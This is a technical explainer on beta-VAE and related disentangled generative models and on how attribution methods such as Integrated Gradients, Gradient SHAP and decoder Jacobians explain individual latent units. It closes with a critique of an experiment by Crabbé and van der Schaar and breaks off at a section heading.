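# Interpreting individual latent units in beta-VAE and related disentangled generative models

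## What is a latent unit, and what would it mean to explain one?

A disentangled generative model is a neural network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers, each called a latent unit, and can turn such a list back into an image. Its designers hope that each unit will track one property of what the image shows, such as an object's horizontal position or size. The best-known example is the β-VAE (beta-VAE), which a group at Google DeepMind published in 2017. Nobody assigns properties to units in advance, so after training, researchers have to work out what each one tracks.

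Attribution methods, which come from research on image classifiers, score each pixel by its influence on a model's output, and a saliency map shows these scores as a picture. A map drawn for each latent unit could be used to look for the unit's meaning. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) tried this in *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models* and noticed that the maps' interpretability seemed unrelated to how strongly the model had disentangled its units. This is less surprising given that a map shows which pixels influence a unit, not what the unit means.

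### The variational autoencoder and the weight β

The β-VAE is a small change to the variational autoencoder, or VAE, which Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, introduced. A VAE consists of two networks. The encoder takes an image x and returns two numbers for each latent unit j, a mean μ_j and a standard deviation σ_j. The model then draws a value

z_j = μ_j + σ_j · ε_j

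where ε_j is fresh noise from a standard normal distribution. The decoder takes the whole code z and returns, for a black-and-white image, the probability that each pixel is white. Writing the draw in this form keeps all the randomness in ε, so gradients can pass through μ and σ and ordinary gradient descent can train both networks together.

For each image, training a β-VAE maximises

E log p(x|z) − β · KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z) )

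The reconstruction term, on the left, is the log-probability that the decoder assigns to the original image, averaged over random draws of z. The KL divergence measures how far the encoder's distribution for this image, q(z|x), is from a fixed prior p(z), which is standard normal in every unit. Setting β = 1 gives the ordinary VAE objective. Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017) set β above 1 in *β-VAE*.

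The KL term penalizes each unit for transmitting information. For a unit with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the penalty is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²). It is zero when μ = 0 and σ = 1, in which case the decoder receives pure noise from that unit. A unit with μ = 1.5 and σ = 0.1 transmits a fairly exact value and has a penalty of about 2.9 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Using that unit improves the training objective only if it raises the log-probability of the reconstruction by more than 2.9 nats when β = 1, or 11.7 nats when β = 4.

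When a unit improves reconstruction too little to offset its KL penalty, training pushes its distribution to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every image. Such a unit is called collapsed. It carries almost no information about the input, and the decoder does not use it. Collapsed units are common, and they are easy to spot because their KL divergence is near zero. They matter here because it is still possible to compute a saliency map for one.

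Raising β therefore tends to worsen reconstruction. Sikka, Zhong and colleagues (2019) proved in *A Closer Look at Disentangling in β-VAE* that, at the optimum, a higher β can never increase the KL term or improve the reconstruction. In practice, Higgins and colleagues saw blurrier images, and their models dropped some properties altogether, particularly those that alter only a few pixels. We would expect models to drop these properties, since they add little to the reconstruction term.

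Higgins and colleagues increased β to encourage disentanglement. They assumed that the images came from a process with a few independent settings, such as position, scale or colour, which are called generative factors. Disentanglement is the degree to which each latent unit responds to one generative factor and ignores the others. In their experiments, it rose and then fell as β increased. When β was too low, several factors remained mixed in one unit. When it was too high, the code had too little capacity for all the factors and mixed them again. Sikka and colleagues likewise argue that the best β for recovering the true factors is finite.

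It is less obvious why penalizing information should separate factors at all. *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) splits the KL term, averaged over the data set, into three parts: the mutual information between image and code, the total correlation (how strongly the units depend on one another across the data set), and how far each unit's overall distribution is from the prior. The β-VAE multiplies all three by β, but Chen and colleagues attribute its success to the penalty on total correlation. Their own model, the TC-VAE (β-TCVAE in the paper), puts the extra weight on that term alone and estimates it from each training batch. At high β, it disentangled better than the β-VAE, whose penalty on mutual information had made the code much less useful.

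Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, independently arrived at an equivalent objective, FactorVAE, but estimated the total correlation differently. They trained an extra network to distinguish real codes from scrambled ones, made by shuffling each unit's values among the images in a batch. The better the network distinguishes them, the more the units depend on one another. On a data set of simple shapes, the best FactorVAE setting averaged about 0.82 on their disentanglement score, compared with about 0.73 for the best β-VAE, at roughly equal reconstruction error.

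Disentanglement requires the units to match the factors one by one, so independence between units is not enough. Kim and Mnih point out that if every unit but one collapsed, the total correlation would be zero, yet the model would not have separated any factors. Higgins and colleagues similarly note that principal component analysis and related methods find independent directions in data that generally do not line up with the factors. Unlabelled data alone cannot guarantee that the units match the factors.

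Other kinds of generative model can have disentangled units too. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, turns random numbers into images, and a variant called InfoGAN trains the generator to keep high mutual information between a few of those numbers and the image. InfoGAN has no encoder like a VAE's, but one of its auxiliary networks can be used in place of one. Diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise step by step, can serve as the decoder of an autoencoder. In *Steering Training Trajectories in Diffusion Representation Learning*, Rasal, Kori and colleagues (2026) trained such models repeatedly and found that runs with similar image quality differed substantially in disentanglement.

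### dSprites and the disentanglement scores

We can check whether a unit matches a factor only when the factors are known. For this purpose, Higgins and colleagues generated 737,280 binary images of 64 by 64 pixels, now known as dSprites. Each image shows one white heart, oval or square on a black background, at one of 6 scales, 40 rotations, 32 horizontal positions and 32 vertical positions. The set contains every combination exactly once (3 × 6 × 40 × 32 × 32 = 737,280), so no factor predicts any other.

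Each image in MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, has a label for its digit but no record of the factors that produced it, such as slant, stroke width or size. A β-VAE trained on MNIST may well have a unit for slant, but there are no true slant values to compare it with.

Higgins and colleagues trained a β-VAE with ten latent units and β = 4 on dSprites, and could interpret five of the units. Unit 6 followed horizontal position, unit 2 vertical position and unit 1 scale. Rotation took two units, 5 and 7, which behaved roughly like the cosine and sine of the angle. None of the five represented shape, so they did not match the dataset's five factors one to one. Kim and Mnih later found that neither the β-VAE nor FactorVAE captured shape reliably.

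Several scores quantify such observations. All of them use either the mean representation, which is the encoder's average code μ for an image before the model adds noise, or the full distribution around it, rather than a single random sample. Saliency maps also need the mean, because a map of the sampled value z_j would include the pixels' effect on σ_j multiplied by the random ε_j, and so would change with each new sample.

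To compute the FactorVAE score, Kim and Mnih hold one factor fixed, such as scale, let the others vary at random, and find the unit whose values vary least relative to its usual spread. If the model has a clean unit for scale, it is this one. They repeat this many times for every factor and use a majority vote to match each unit to a factor. The score is the share of cases in which this matching gives the right factor.

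Chen and colleagues' **mutual information gap (MIG)** compares the two units that carry the most information about each factor. They subtract the second unit's information from the first's, divide by the factor's total information, and average over the factors. For example, horizontal position in dSprites has 32 equally likely values, or 5 bits. If the best unit carries 4 bits about it and the next best carries 0.5, the gap is 3.5/5, or 0.7. If the top two units carry equal information about a factor, the gap is about zero, so the sine-and-cosine pair above would score close to zero, however orderly it looks to a person.

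**DCI**, a score by Eastwood and Williams, is named after the initials of its three sub-scores. Kim and Mnih describe the method as training a regression to predict the known factors from the code, then inspecting the regression's weights. The disentanglement sub-score is high when each unit matters for predicting only one factor.

The scores do not agree well enough to treat "disentangled" as a single measurement. Kim and Mnih designed the FactorVAE score after finding a flaw in an earlier score from Higgins and colleagues, which was based on a linear classifier. They trained a β-VAE that ignored rotation entirely and still scored 100 per cent on the earlier score. The β-VAE's original result on that score, 99.2 per cent against 61.6 for a plain VAE, is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Across models, Kim and Mnih report a correlation of 0.40 between the two scores and call it fairly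 high, which overstates the agreement. More recently, Rasal and colleagues trained an existing diffusion autoencoder ten times on Shapes3D, a set of coloured three-dimensional scenes with six known factors. The same models averaged 0.92 on the FactorVAE score, 0.83 on DCI and 0.22 on MIG.

All three scores require the true factors. Kim and Mnih write that for photographs of faces or chairs, the only available check is to look at latent traversals, which are rows of images that the decoder produces while one unit varies and the others stay fixed. A person then has to name what changes along the row. A method that could identify a unit's factor from the model alone would be valuable for unlabeled data, and saliency maps are an obvious candidate.

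### Reading, changing and standing for

An attribution is a score for how much one input feature contributes to one output of a model. Crabbé and van der Schaar stress that the user must pick a single output before an attribution method can compute anything. This is easy with a classifier because its outputs have names. The user can pick "cat" and get a map of the pixels that contribute to that output. The encoder of a β-VAE outputs a mean for each latent unit, but the units have only numbers. A map for unit 6 shows which pixels contribute to its mean, but not what the unit represents.

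People who ask what a unit "does" may be asking any of these:

- Which pixels does the unit read? An encoder map answers this. It shows which pixels of the input raise or lower the unit's value.
- Which pixels does the unit change? A decoder map answers this. It shows which pixels of the output change when the unit's value changes and the rest of the code stays put.
- Which factor does the unit stand for? The answer is the name of a property, such as "horizontal position".

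An example shows how much the answers can differ. Suppose a dSprites image contains a heart of 150 white pixels centred on column 20 of 64, and one unit tracks horizontal position. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the encoder computes this unit's value as the average column of all white pixels.

Now add one stray white pixel. In column 50 it pulls the average about 0.2 columns to the right. In column 5 it pulls the average 0.1 columns to the left, and in column 20 it does nothing. So an encoder map that shows sensitivity to small changes is blank along the vertical line through the middle of the heart and grows stronger towards both sides of the picture, with opposite signs. Its largest values lie in the empty black area far from the heart. (Attribution methods that compare the image with an all-black one would blank out the background and leave only the heart, so even "which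 pixels does it read" depends on the formula.)

The decoder map looks nothing like this. Raising the unit just enough for the decoder to draw the heart one column further right changes only a thin rim of pixels, perhaps thirty of the 4,096. Pixels along the heart's left edges turn black, and pixels along its right edges turn white. The inside of the heart stays white, and the rest of the background stays black. The stray pixel in column 50, to which the encoder was so sensitive, does not change.

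No single picture, including either of these, can show that a unit stands for horizontal position. That depends on how the unit behaves over the whole data set, and a saliency map describes only one image. A unit stands for horizontal position if its value climbs from left to right and stays level when anything else varies. To establish this, Higgins and colleagues averaged the unit's mean at each of the 1,024 positions over all shapes, scales and rotations, which is 720 images per position. They also plotted the unit's mean against scale and against rotation.

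Someone who sees only the maps has to guess the factor and can guess wrong. Units that stand for the same factor can have different encoder maps. For example, an encoder that averaged only the leftmost and rightmost white columns would give nearly the same value as the encoder above on every dSprites image, without using the pixels in between. Units can also share the same maps without standing for the same factor. A unit that followed horizontal position in images of hearts but scale in images of squares could produce exactly the two maps just described for this heart, and neither map would show how the unit responds to squares.

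## How is a saliency map computed for one latent unit?

An attribution method needs a single output to explain. The simplest map for latent unit j uses the encoder's mean for that unit, μ_j(x), in place of a classifier's class score and leaves the rest of the method unchanged. Captum, an open-source library of attribution methods, includes a version of Gradient SHAP (explained below) that takes the index of any neuron instead of a class.

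### The plain gradient

One of the earliest saliency maps is the gradient of the output with respect to each pixel x_i. For a latent unit, this is

a_i = ∂μ_j(x) / ∂x_i

One backward pass through the encoder gives the derivative of the unit with respect to every pixel. A positive derivative means that brightening the pixel slightly would raise the unit's value, and a negative derivative means that it would lower it.

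Suppose an encoder tracks horizontal position with a unit that adds up (c − 32)/1500 over all white pixels, where c is the pixel's column. A heart of 150 white pixels centred on column 20 gives the unit a value of 150 × (−12)/1500, or −1.2. The gradient at each pixel is (c − 32)/1500, so the map is the same for every image. It is negative on the left and positive on the right, and black background pixels have the same gradient as heart pixels in the same column.

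Real encoders are not linear, and their gradients can miss pixels that matter. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this with a one-input network, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the map would mark the input as irrelevant, even though raising it from 0 to 2 changed the output from 0 to 1. A latent unit's mean can also level off, for instance when a pen stroke is already so bright that brightening it further has no effect on the mean.

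### Integrated Gradients, the baseline and completeness

To get around this, Sundararajan and colleagues proposed Integrated Gradients. The user picks a baseline x′, often a black image, and fades it gradually into the real image x. At each step of the fade, the method computes the gradient, and it then averages these gradients and multiplies by how far each pixel has moved:

a_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂μ_j(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x_i dα

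In the one-input example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average is ½, the input moved by 2, and the attribution is 1, which is exactly the change in the output. (The appendix of Crabbé and van der Schaar prints the path as starting at x instead of x′. This looks like a misprint, since they ran Captum's code, which starts at the baseline.)

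That the attribution equals the change in output is no coincidence. By the chain rule, the sum over pixels of (x_i − x′_i) times the gradient is the rate at which μ_j changes as α increases. Integrating that rate from 0 to 1 gives the total change:

Σ_i a_i = μ_j(x) − μ_j(x′)

This property is called completeness. If a unit's mean is 1.5 for an image and −0.2 for the black baseline, the pixel attributions must sum to the difference, 1.7. Plain gradients do not have this property.

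Completeness also lets users check the computation. Software approximates the integral with a finite number of steps, which Sundararajan and colleagues say usually takes 20 to 300 calls to the network. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) recommends comparing the sum of the attributions with the actual change in output and adding steps if the gap is large.

Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline for which the output is near zero, so that the attributions can be read as a breakdown of the output itself. This makes sense for a class score, where a value near zero means that the network has detected little evidence of the class. For a latent unit, zero has no such meaning. In the running example, the unit's value is zero for a heart centred on column 32. The negative attributions in the heart's left half cancel the positive ones in its right half,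 even though the unit encodes the position correctly.

A black image is an odd reference for dSprites because every image in the data set contains a shape. The encoder was not trained on a black image and may return any value for one. The averaging encoder from the previous section has no defined value on a black image, because there are no shape pixels whose columns it can average.

The choice of baseline also affects which pixels can receive attribution, because the factor (x_i − x′_i) is zero wherever the image and the baseline have the same colour. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* describes the method as blind to the baseline colour, and gives the example of a killer whale whose black parts do not show up in the map. On dSprites with a black baseline, the entire background is exactly zero for every unit. The position unit above keeps its attributions of (c − 32)/1500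 on the heart and loses them everywhere else. These zeros are not evidence that the encoder ignores the background, because the formula produces them whatever the encoder does.

One alternative is to average over many baselines drawn from the training images, a method called expected gradients. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) shows that the attributions then sum to the output minus its average over the baselines. This suits a β-VAE well, because in a well-trained model that average should be close to zero. Adding a constant to a unit's mean for every image would not affect reconstruction, since the decoder could subtract it again, but the KL term penalizes the squared mean, and this penalty is smallest when the unit's mean averages zero over the training set. The attributions should therefore sum to roughly the unit's value. Background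 pixels can also receive attributions, because they are white in some of the baselines.

Maps that satisfy completeness can still differ widely. The straight fade from baseline to image is only one path, and *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) restates the result that any other path also preserves completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the function min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated Gradients assigns the whole change of 1 to x₁, which is the smaller value all along the path. The Shapley–Shubik method switches the inputs on one at a time and averages over both orders, which gives ½ to each. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer over the other "seems somewhat subjective".

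Integrated Gradients has been argued to be the only path method that always treats interchangeable inputs alike. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, point out that other researchers have found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and use different sets of axioms to identify the method uniquely. Even if one accepts these axioms, they determine the saliency map only after the user has chosen a baseline.

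### Gradient SHAP

Crabbé and van der Schaar drew their maps of single units with Gradient SHAP, using a black baseline. It replaces the even steps of Integrated Gradients with random ones:

a_i = (x_i − x′_i) · E[ ∂μ_j(x′ + U(x − x′) + ε) / ∂x_i ]

Here U is a random number between 0 and 1, ε is random noise, and E is the average over many draws. The baseline can be random too. Captum's *algorithms comparison matrix* lists the method as using several baselines per image, and the library's documentation recommends using more than one.

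With a single black baseline and no noise, the formula has the same expected value as Integrated Gradients, so it also leaves the background blank. It is less exact when there are few draws. By default, Captum takes five draws and adds no noise. In the one-input example, each draw has an even chance of landing on the sloping part of the function, so five draws can give an attribution of 0, 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 or 2, but never the correct value of 1. Crabbé and van der Schaar list Gradient SHAP as complete, which is true of the average over infinitely many draws. A map from a few draws will contain some sampling noise, so two runs on the same unit and image can differ.

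### Attention maps from the last convolutional layer

In *Towards Visually Explaining Variational Autoencoders*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2019) stopped the backward pass before it reached the pixels. They adapted a technique from the class activation map family. According to *LaFAM* (2024), the original 2016 version summed the channels of a classifier's last convolutional layer, weighted by the output layer's weights, and worked for only one type of architecture. Later versions, such as Grad-CAM, compute the weights from gradients instead. Liu and colleagues replaced the class score with a latent unit.

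A convolutional layer's output is a stack of channels, each a small grid of activations that records where in the image some pattern occurs. The recipe for unit j is as follows:

1. Encode the image and draw a random code z, as in training.
2. Compute the gradient of z_j with respect to every activation in the last convolutional layer.
3. Average these gradients over all positions in each channel k. This gives one weight per channel, w_k.
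4. Add up the channels A_k, each multiplied by its weight, to get one grid.
5. Apply ReLU, so that negative cells become zero: M_j = ReLU(Σ_k w_k A_k).

The method computes the map from the latent unit's sampled value instead of its mean. Liu and colleagues note that repeated sampling would therefore give a distribution of maps.

The ReLU step keeps the places that push the unit up and discards those that push it down. This is defensible for a classifier, since a user who wants to know why the network chose "cat" may not care about evidence against it. But the sign of a latent unit is arbitrary. If we flip the sign of unit j in a trained VAE's encoder and have the decoder flip it back, the new model makes the same reconstructions, has the same KL penalty and is just as disentangled. All the weights w_k for that unit have changed sign, however, so ReLU now keeps exactly the places it discarded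 before. The two equivalent models therefore have maps that do not overlap for what is effectively the same unit. Showing both the positive and negative parts of the map would solve this.

Averaging the gradients in step 3 causes a less obvious problem for units that track position. Suppose one channel is a copy of the image, and the unit is the position unit from the running example. The gradient is negative in the left half of the grid and positive in the right half, so its average is nearly zero. The channel gets almost no weight, even though the unit depends on nothing else. The resulting map is a faint copy of the heart, or blank if the tiny weight is negative. How much a real encoder loses this way depends on its channels. But convolutional channels respond to the same pattern wherever it occurs, so later layers have to compute position by weighting different places differently, and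 averaging removes those differences.

The maps are also coarse, because convolutional layers usually shrink the image. In one of Liu and colleagues' experiments, the input was 100 by 100 pixels and the three convolutional layers produced grids of 50 by 50, 25 by 25 and 12 by 12, so each cell in the last grid covers about 8 by 8 pixels. The dSprites encoder that Crabbé and van der Schaar used halves the image four times, from 64 pixels across to 4. An attention map from its last convolutional layer would have 16 cells, each 16 pixels wide, and a small heart could fit inside one of them. An earlier layer gives a finer grid, but its channels capture simpler patterns.

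Liu and colleagues write that each unit's map has consistent high-response regions across different images. Their evidence is a figure showing the maps of three units on several samples. They do not measure the consistency, which is hard to judge by eye. If the objects in a data set are all centred and similar in outline, any two maps will tend to highlight the same places. A better test would check whether the maps of one unit on different images are more alike than the maps of different units on those same images. Liu and colleagues also trained with a loss that penalizes overlap between the maps of two units.

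### Concept saliency maps

Brocki and Chung (2019), in *Concept Saliency Maps to Visualize Relevant Features in Deep Generative Models*, choose a different number to differentiate. They start from a property they can name, such as smiling. They take the average code of images that have the property and subtract the average code of images that lack it. The result is a concept vector v, a direction in the latent space. The concept score of an image is the dot product of v with the image's code, and the saliency map is the gradient of this score with respect to the pixels. Written out in terms of units, the map is

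a_i = Σ_j v_j · ∂μ_j(x) / ∂x_i

if the code is the encoder's mean. So a concept map is a weighted sum of the gradient maps of all the units. If v is 1 for one unit and 0 for all the others, the sum reduces to the plain gradient map of that unit. A single-unit map is therefore a concept map whose concept happens to lie along an axis. The practical difference is that Brocki and Chung know what their vector stands for before they draw anything, because they built it from labelled images.

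Their VAE had 400 latent units and no disentanglement penalty, so they had no particular reason to expect a single unit to encode smiling. They trained it on CelebA, a set of about 200,000 face photographs labeled for 40 attributes, and used 2,000 images per attribute to build the vectors. The maps for eyebrows and hats highlighted the right regions. The map for eyeglasses also highlighted the right region but left the dark glasses themselves dark.

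To find out why, Brocki and Chung pasted blue squares into some photographs and black squares into others. For both colours, the concept score clearly separated images with a square from those without. But the saliency map showed only parts of the black square's edges, while it showed the blue square. Since the encoder had detected the black square, they attributed the failure to how they computed the gradient.

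They used guided backpropagation and a variant called RectGrad instead of the plain gradient, which tends to give noisy maps. Both methods pass a gradient back to a neuron only if the neuron's activation times the incoming gradient exceeds a threshold. If software applies the same rule to the input pixels, a black pixel never receives a gradient, because its value is zero. This is probably at least part of the explanation. Sundararajan and colleagues had already criticized guided backpropagation because, like the plain gradient, it can assign zero to an input that changed the output. For a latent unit, these variants should give cleaner maps, but not a complete account of which inputs the encoder uses.

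### The decoder map

All the maps so far start from the encoder. To see which pixels a unit changes, we have to differentiate the decoder instead. Let g_i(z) be the value that the decoder gives output pixel i for the code z. Collecting the derivatives of every pixel with respect to every unit gives a matrix, the decoder's Jacobian:

J_ij = ∂g_i(z) / ∂z_j

The decoder's Jacobian J, which contains the derivative of each pixel with respect to each latent unit, has one row per pixel and one column per unit. If we change unit j by a small amount δ and hold the other units fixed, the image changes by approximately δ times column j. That column, arranged as a picture, is the decoder map of unit j. Computing it requires no baseline. For dSprites with ten units, J has 4,096 rows and ten columns, which give ten maps. We can easily approximate column j by decoding the code once with z_j slightly raised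 and once with it slightly lowered, subtracting the second image from the first, and dividing by the difference between the two values of z_j.

For black-and-white images, the decoder usually ends in a sigmoid function, which turns a number l_i into a probability p_i between 0 and 1. The chain rule then gives

J_ij = p_i(1 − p_i) · ∂l_i / ∂z_j

The factor p_i(1 − p_i) is 0.25 when p_i is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p_i is 0.01 or 0.99. A decoder map is therefore strongest where p_i is close to 0.5, which on dSprites is mostly along the edges of the shape. A pixel well inside the heart has a value near zero in the map, although a large enough shift would turn it black. Differentiating l_i instead of p_i removes this effect.

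The decoder map can look nothing like the encoder map of the same unit, as the stray-pixel example showed, and we can now say why. Suppose the encoder recovers codes perfectly, so that decoding z and encoding the result gives z again. Differentiating this relation gives

Σ_i (∂μ_j/∂x_i) · J_ik = 1 if k = j, and 0 if k ≠ j

If we multiply unit j's encoder map by a decoder map, pixel by pixel, the products sum to 1 for unit j's own decoder map and 0 for any other unit's. Ten units give ten equations for the encoder map's 4,096 values, so many different encoder maps satisfy them. The equations restrict only how the encoder responds to changes that the decoder can produce, such as moving the heart. Its responses to changes that the decoder cannot produce, such as a lone white pixel in the background, can dominate the encoder map without affecting how well the model reconstructs its training images.

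Brocki and Chung also used a simpler method for a model of gene activity in slices of a mouse's olfactory bulb. They passed the concept vectors themselves through the decoder and displayed the output. For a single unit, this would mean decoding a code that is 1 in that unit and 0 elsewhere. Because no second image is subtracted from the result, it does not separate the unit's contribution from what the decoder would output regardless of that unit.

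The table compares the methods as applied to one unit, or to one concept vector.

| Method | Derivative | Baseline | Are signs kept? | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Unit's mean, by input pixel | None | Yes | Full image |
| Integrated Gradients | Unit's mean, by input pixel, averaged along a path | One | Yes | Full image |
| Gradient SHAP | Unit's mean, by input pixel, at random points on a path | One or, preferably, several | Yes | Full image |
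| Attention map | Unit's sampled value, by activation in the last convolutional layer | None | No, ReLU removes negative values | Grid of that layer, such as 12 × 12 for a 100 × 100 image |
| Concept saliency map | Dot product of code and concept vector, by input pixel | None, but the vector needs example images | Yes with the plain gradient, no if the user clips negative values | Full image |
| Decoder map | Output pixels, by the unit's value | None | Yes | Full image |

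## Do saliency maps reveal which factor a unit encodes?

Crabbé and van der Schaar trained disentangled models, 240 of them by their account, and computed saliency maps for each latent unit. They concluded that the maps of single units are hard to interpret on their own. They also found that raising β, which they expected to strengthen disentanglement, did not reliably make the units' maps more distinct. (They asked because their own label-free score adds the maps of all the units together, which could destroy information if each map had a clear meaning.)

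The first conclusion is well supported and would probably hold even for a perfectly disentangled model. The second has weaker support because the experiment never measured disentanglement, and its black baseline restricted every unit's map to the same pixels.

### The experiment

Crabbé and van der Schaar tested the β-VAE and the TC-VAE, which puts the extra weight on total correlation alone. For each data set, they trained 20 models of each kind at each of β = 1, 5 and 10, for a total of 120. The MNIST models had three latent units and the dSprites models had six. For each image in a held-out test set, they computed the Gradient SHAP score of every pixel for every unit's mean, with a black image as the baseline.

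At β = 1, both objectives reduce to the ordinary VAE objective, so 40 of the 120 models for each data set had no added pressure to disentangle.

Crabbé and van der Schaar printed maps from the models whose units had the least correlated maps. They reasoned that it would be easiest to work out what each unit specialises in if the units relied on different parts of the image. These models are therefore favourable cases. On MNIST, the model they selected was a β-VAE with β = 10. On dSprites, it was a TC-VAE with β = 1, which is equivalent to an ordinary VAE, so only the MNIST maps in their main figure come from a model with any extra pressure to disentangle.

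### What the maps looked like

Crabbé and van der Schaar printed the maps for four test images from each data set and described three problems:

- A unit can respond to one image and not to a similar one. Unit 1 of the MNIST model has a clear map for the first image and almost none for the second.
- The highlighted region can move between similar images. Unit 4 of the dSprites model highlights the inside of a square in one image and only the edges of a square in another.
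- Several units can highlight the same region of one image. This happens in both data sets.

They saw the same problems in the maps of models trained with β = 1, which they printed in an appendix.

These maps are certainly hard to read. But the first two problems could also occur with a unit that encodes a single factor perfectly.

Completeness could explain the first problem. It means that a unit's scores sum to its value for the image minus its value for a black image. If a unit tracks slant and has the same value for a black image as for an upright digit, the scores for the upright digit sum to zero and the map may be nearly blank. When the same digit leans to the right, the unit has a different value, so the map has to show something. The colour scale could also contribute. Crabbé and van der Schaar used one scale for all the maps of an image, so a unit can look inactive just because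 another unit has much larger scores.

To illustrate the second problem, we return to the unit that adds up (c − 32)/1500 over all white pixels, where c is the pixel's column. With a black baseline, each white pixel's score is (c − 32)/1500 and each black pixel's score is zero. Suppose the heart is 15 columns wide. When its centre is at column 20, it covers columns 13 to 27, and its scores run from −0.013 on the left to −0.003 on the right, so the map shows the whole heart. When its centre is at column 32, the scores run from −0.005 on the left through zero in the middle to 0.005 on the right, so the map shows the two sides of the heart and leaves the middle blank.

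The encoder computed the same sum both times, and the unit tracks only horizontal position, but the highlighted region still moved from the whole shape to its sides, much as it did in the dSprites model. Someone who saw only these two maps could easily conclude that the unit was unstable. To recognise it as a position unit, they would have to compare many maps and know where the heart was in each image. If they knew that, they could plot the unit's value against position without using the maps.

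Crabbé and van der Schaar judged the maps by eye. They did not run the more direct test of showing people the maps of a dSprites unit, asking them to name its factor, and checking the answers against the known factors. Their numerical results are about a related question, whether different units have different maps.

### Two measures of overlap

The first measure is the Pearson correlation that they had used to choose the models. Let A_j be the list of unit j's scores at every pixel of every test image. For units j and k, the correlation is

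r_jk = cov(A_j, A_k) / (sd(A_j) · sd(A_k))

where cov is the covariance and sd the standard deviation. Averaging r_jk over all pairs of different units gives one number per model. Crabbé and van der Schaar then computed the Spearman rank correlation, ρ, between this number and β. It is 1 if the maps always become more correlated as β rises, and −1 if they always become less correlated.

As β increased, the saliency maps became very slightly less correlated on MNIST (ρ = −0.15) and became more correlated on dSprites (ρ = 0.43). If stronger disentanglement separated the maps, ρ should have been clearly negative on both datasets.

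These numbers are more reliable the more models they are based on. *[Re] Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models* (Langezaal, Belleman and colleagues, 2023) reports that the public code trains five models per setting, although the original paper gives 20. That would make 30 models per data set instead of 120. By the usual approximation, chance alone produces a ρ beyond ±0.18 about 5% of the time with 120 models, and beyond ±0.36 equally often with 30. The dSprites result passes both thresholds and the MNIST result passes neither, so we should treat MNIST as showing no trend. ρ measures only how consistently the correlation rises or falls with β, not by how much.

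In an appendix, Crabbé and van der Schaar added a second measure, entropy, to find out how many units share each pixel. Let s_j be unit j's score at one pixel. They convert the scores into shares,

p_j = |s_j| / Σ_k |s_k|

and compute the entropy of the shares:

S = −Σ_j p_j ln p_j

If only one unit has a nonzero score at the pixel, S is 0. If all the units have equally large scores, S is at its maximum, the logarithm of the number of units, which is ln 3 (about 1.10) for the MNIST models and ln 6 (about 1.79) for the dSprites models. S is then averaged over the test images, excluding pixels where every unit scores zero.

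Entropy fell as β rose (ρ = −0.56 on MNIST and −0.76 on dSprites), so at higher β, fewer units account for most of the score at a typical pixel. Crabbé and van der Schaar add that the entropies stayed fairly close to their maximum, which they take to mean that several units are active at each pixel.

That last point is weaker than it sounds, because entropy can stay high even when one unit scores much higher than the others. Suppose one of six units has half of the total score at a pixel, and the other five have a tenth each. The leading unit's score is five times that of any other, yet the entropy is 1.50, or 84 per cent of the maximum.

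The maps on dSprites became more correlated while their entropy fell. Both can happen together because a map's overall strength affects entropy but not correlation. Suppose one unit's map is an exact copy of another's at a tenth of the strength. Their correlation is 1, but the shares at every pixel are 10/11 and 1/11, so the entropy is 0.30, less than half the maximum of 0.69.

Now suppose that the first unit's scores are ten times the second's in the left half of a shape and a tenth of the second's in the right half. The shares at each pixel are again 10/11 and 1/11, and the entropy is again 0.30, but the correlation within the shape is −1. Unlike the units in the first example, these two have divided the image between them, so low entropy alone cannot distinguish the two cases.

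Crabbé and van der Schaar suspected something like the first example in their dSprites model. The model's sixth unit looked inactive, and they suggested that its saliency map might resemble the other units' maps but be much weaker.

Weak maps are to be expected at high β because more units collapse. A collapsed unit's mean hardly changes from image to image, so its scores are usually small. If six units start with equal shares and one stops contributing, the entropy falls from ln 6 (1.79) to ln 5 (1.61), although the other five could overlap exactly as before. The fall in entropy is therefore not good evidence that higher β makes units specialise in different pixels.

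Collapsed units, which the decoder ignores, also distort the average correlation, because a faint map counts as much as a strong one. Six units form 15 pairs, and one collapsed unit belongs to five of them. If two units collapse, nine pairs include at least one of them. Crabbé and van der Schaar could have removed these pairs by leaving out units with a KL divergence near zero, but they do not report doing so.

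### β as a stand-in for disentanglement

Crabbé and van der Schaar examined whether disentanglement makes saliency maps more distinct. They assumed that disentanglement increases with β and used β as a proxy for it. They did not report MIG, DCI, the FactorVAE score or any other disentanglement score for their models.

This assumption is doubtful over the range they chose. In Higgins and colleagues' experiments, disentanglement fell again when β was too high, so a β-VAE with β = 10 may well be less disentangled than one with β = 5. The experiment also combined two model families in which β has different effects. Setting β = 10 restricts the code much less in a TC-VAE than in a β-VAE, because β doesn't change a TC-VAE's penalty on mutual information.

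This would be easy to fix on dSprites, where the true factors are known. We could compute MIG for each trained model and compare it with the correlation between that model's maps. We should also compare models trained with the same β, because retraining can change how disentangled a model is. If the best-disentangled models at β = 5 had maps as correlated as the worst, that would be strong evidence for Crabbé and van der Schaar's conclusion. We couldn't make this comparison on MNIST, because the data set has no record of its factors.

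So far, the evidence suggests only that raising β does not reliably separate the saliency maps. Crabbé and van der Schaar argue more broadly that there was little reason to expect distinct maps, because different factors can affect the same pixels. They may be right, but their experiment does not show how the maps change with disentanglement itself.

### What the black baseline does to the comparison

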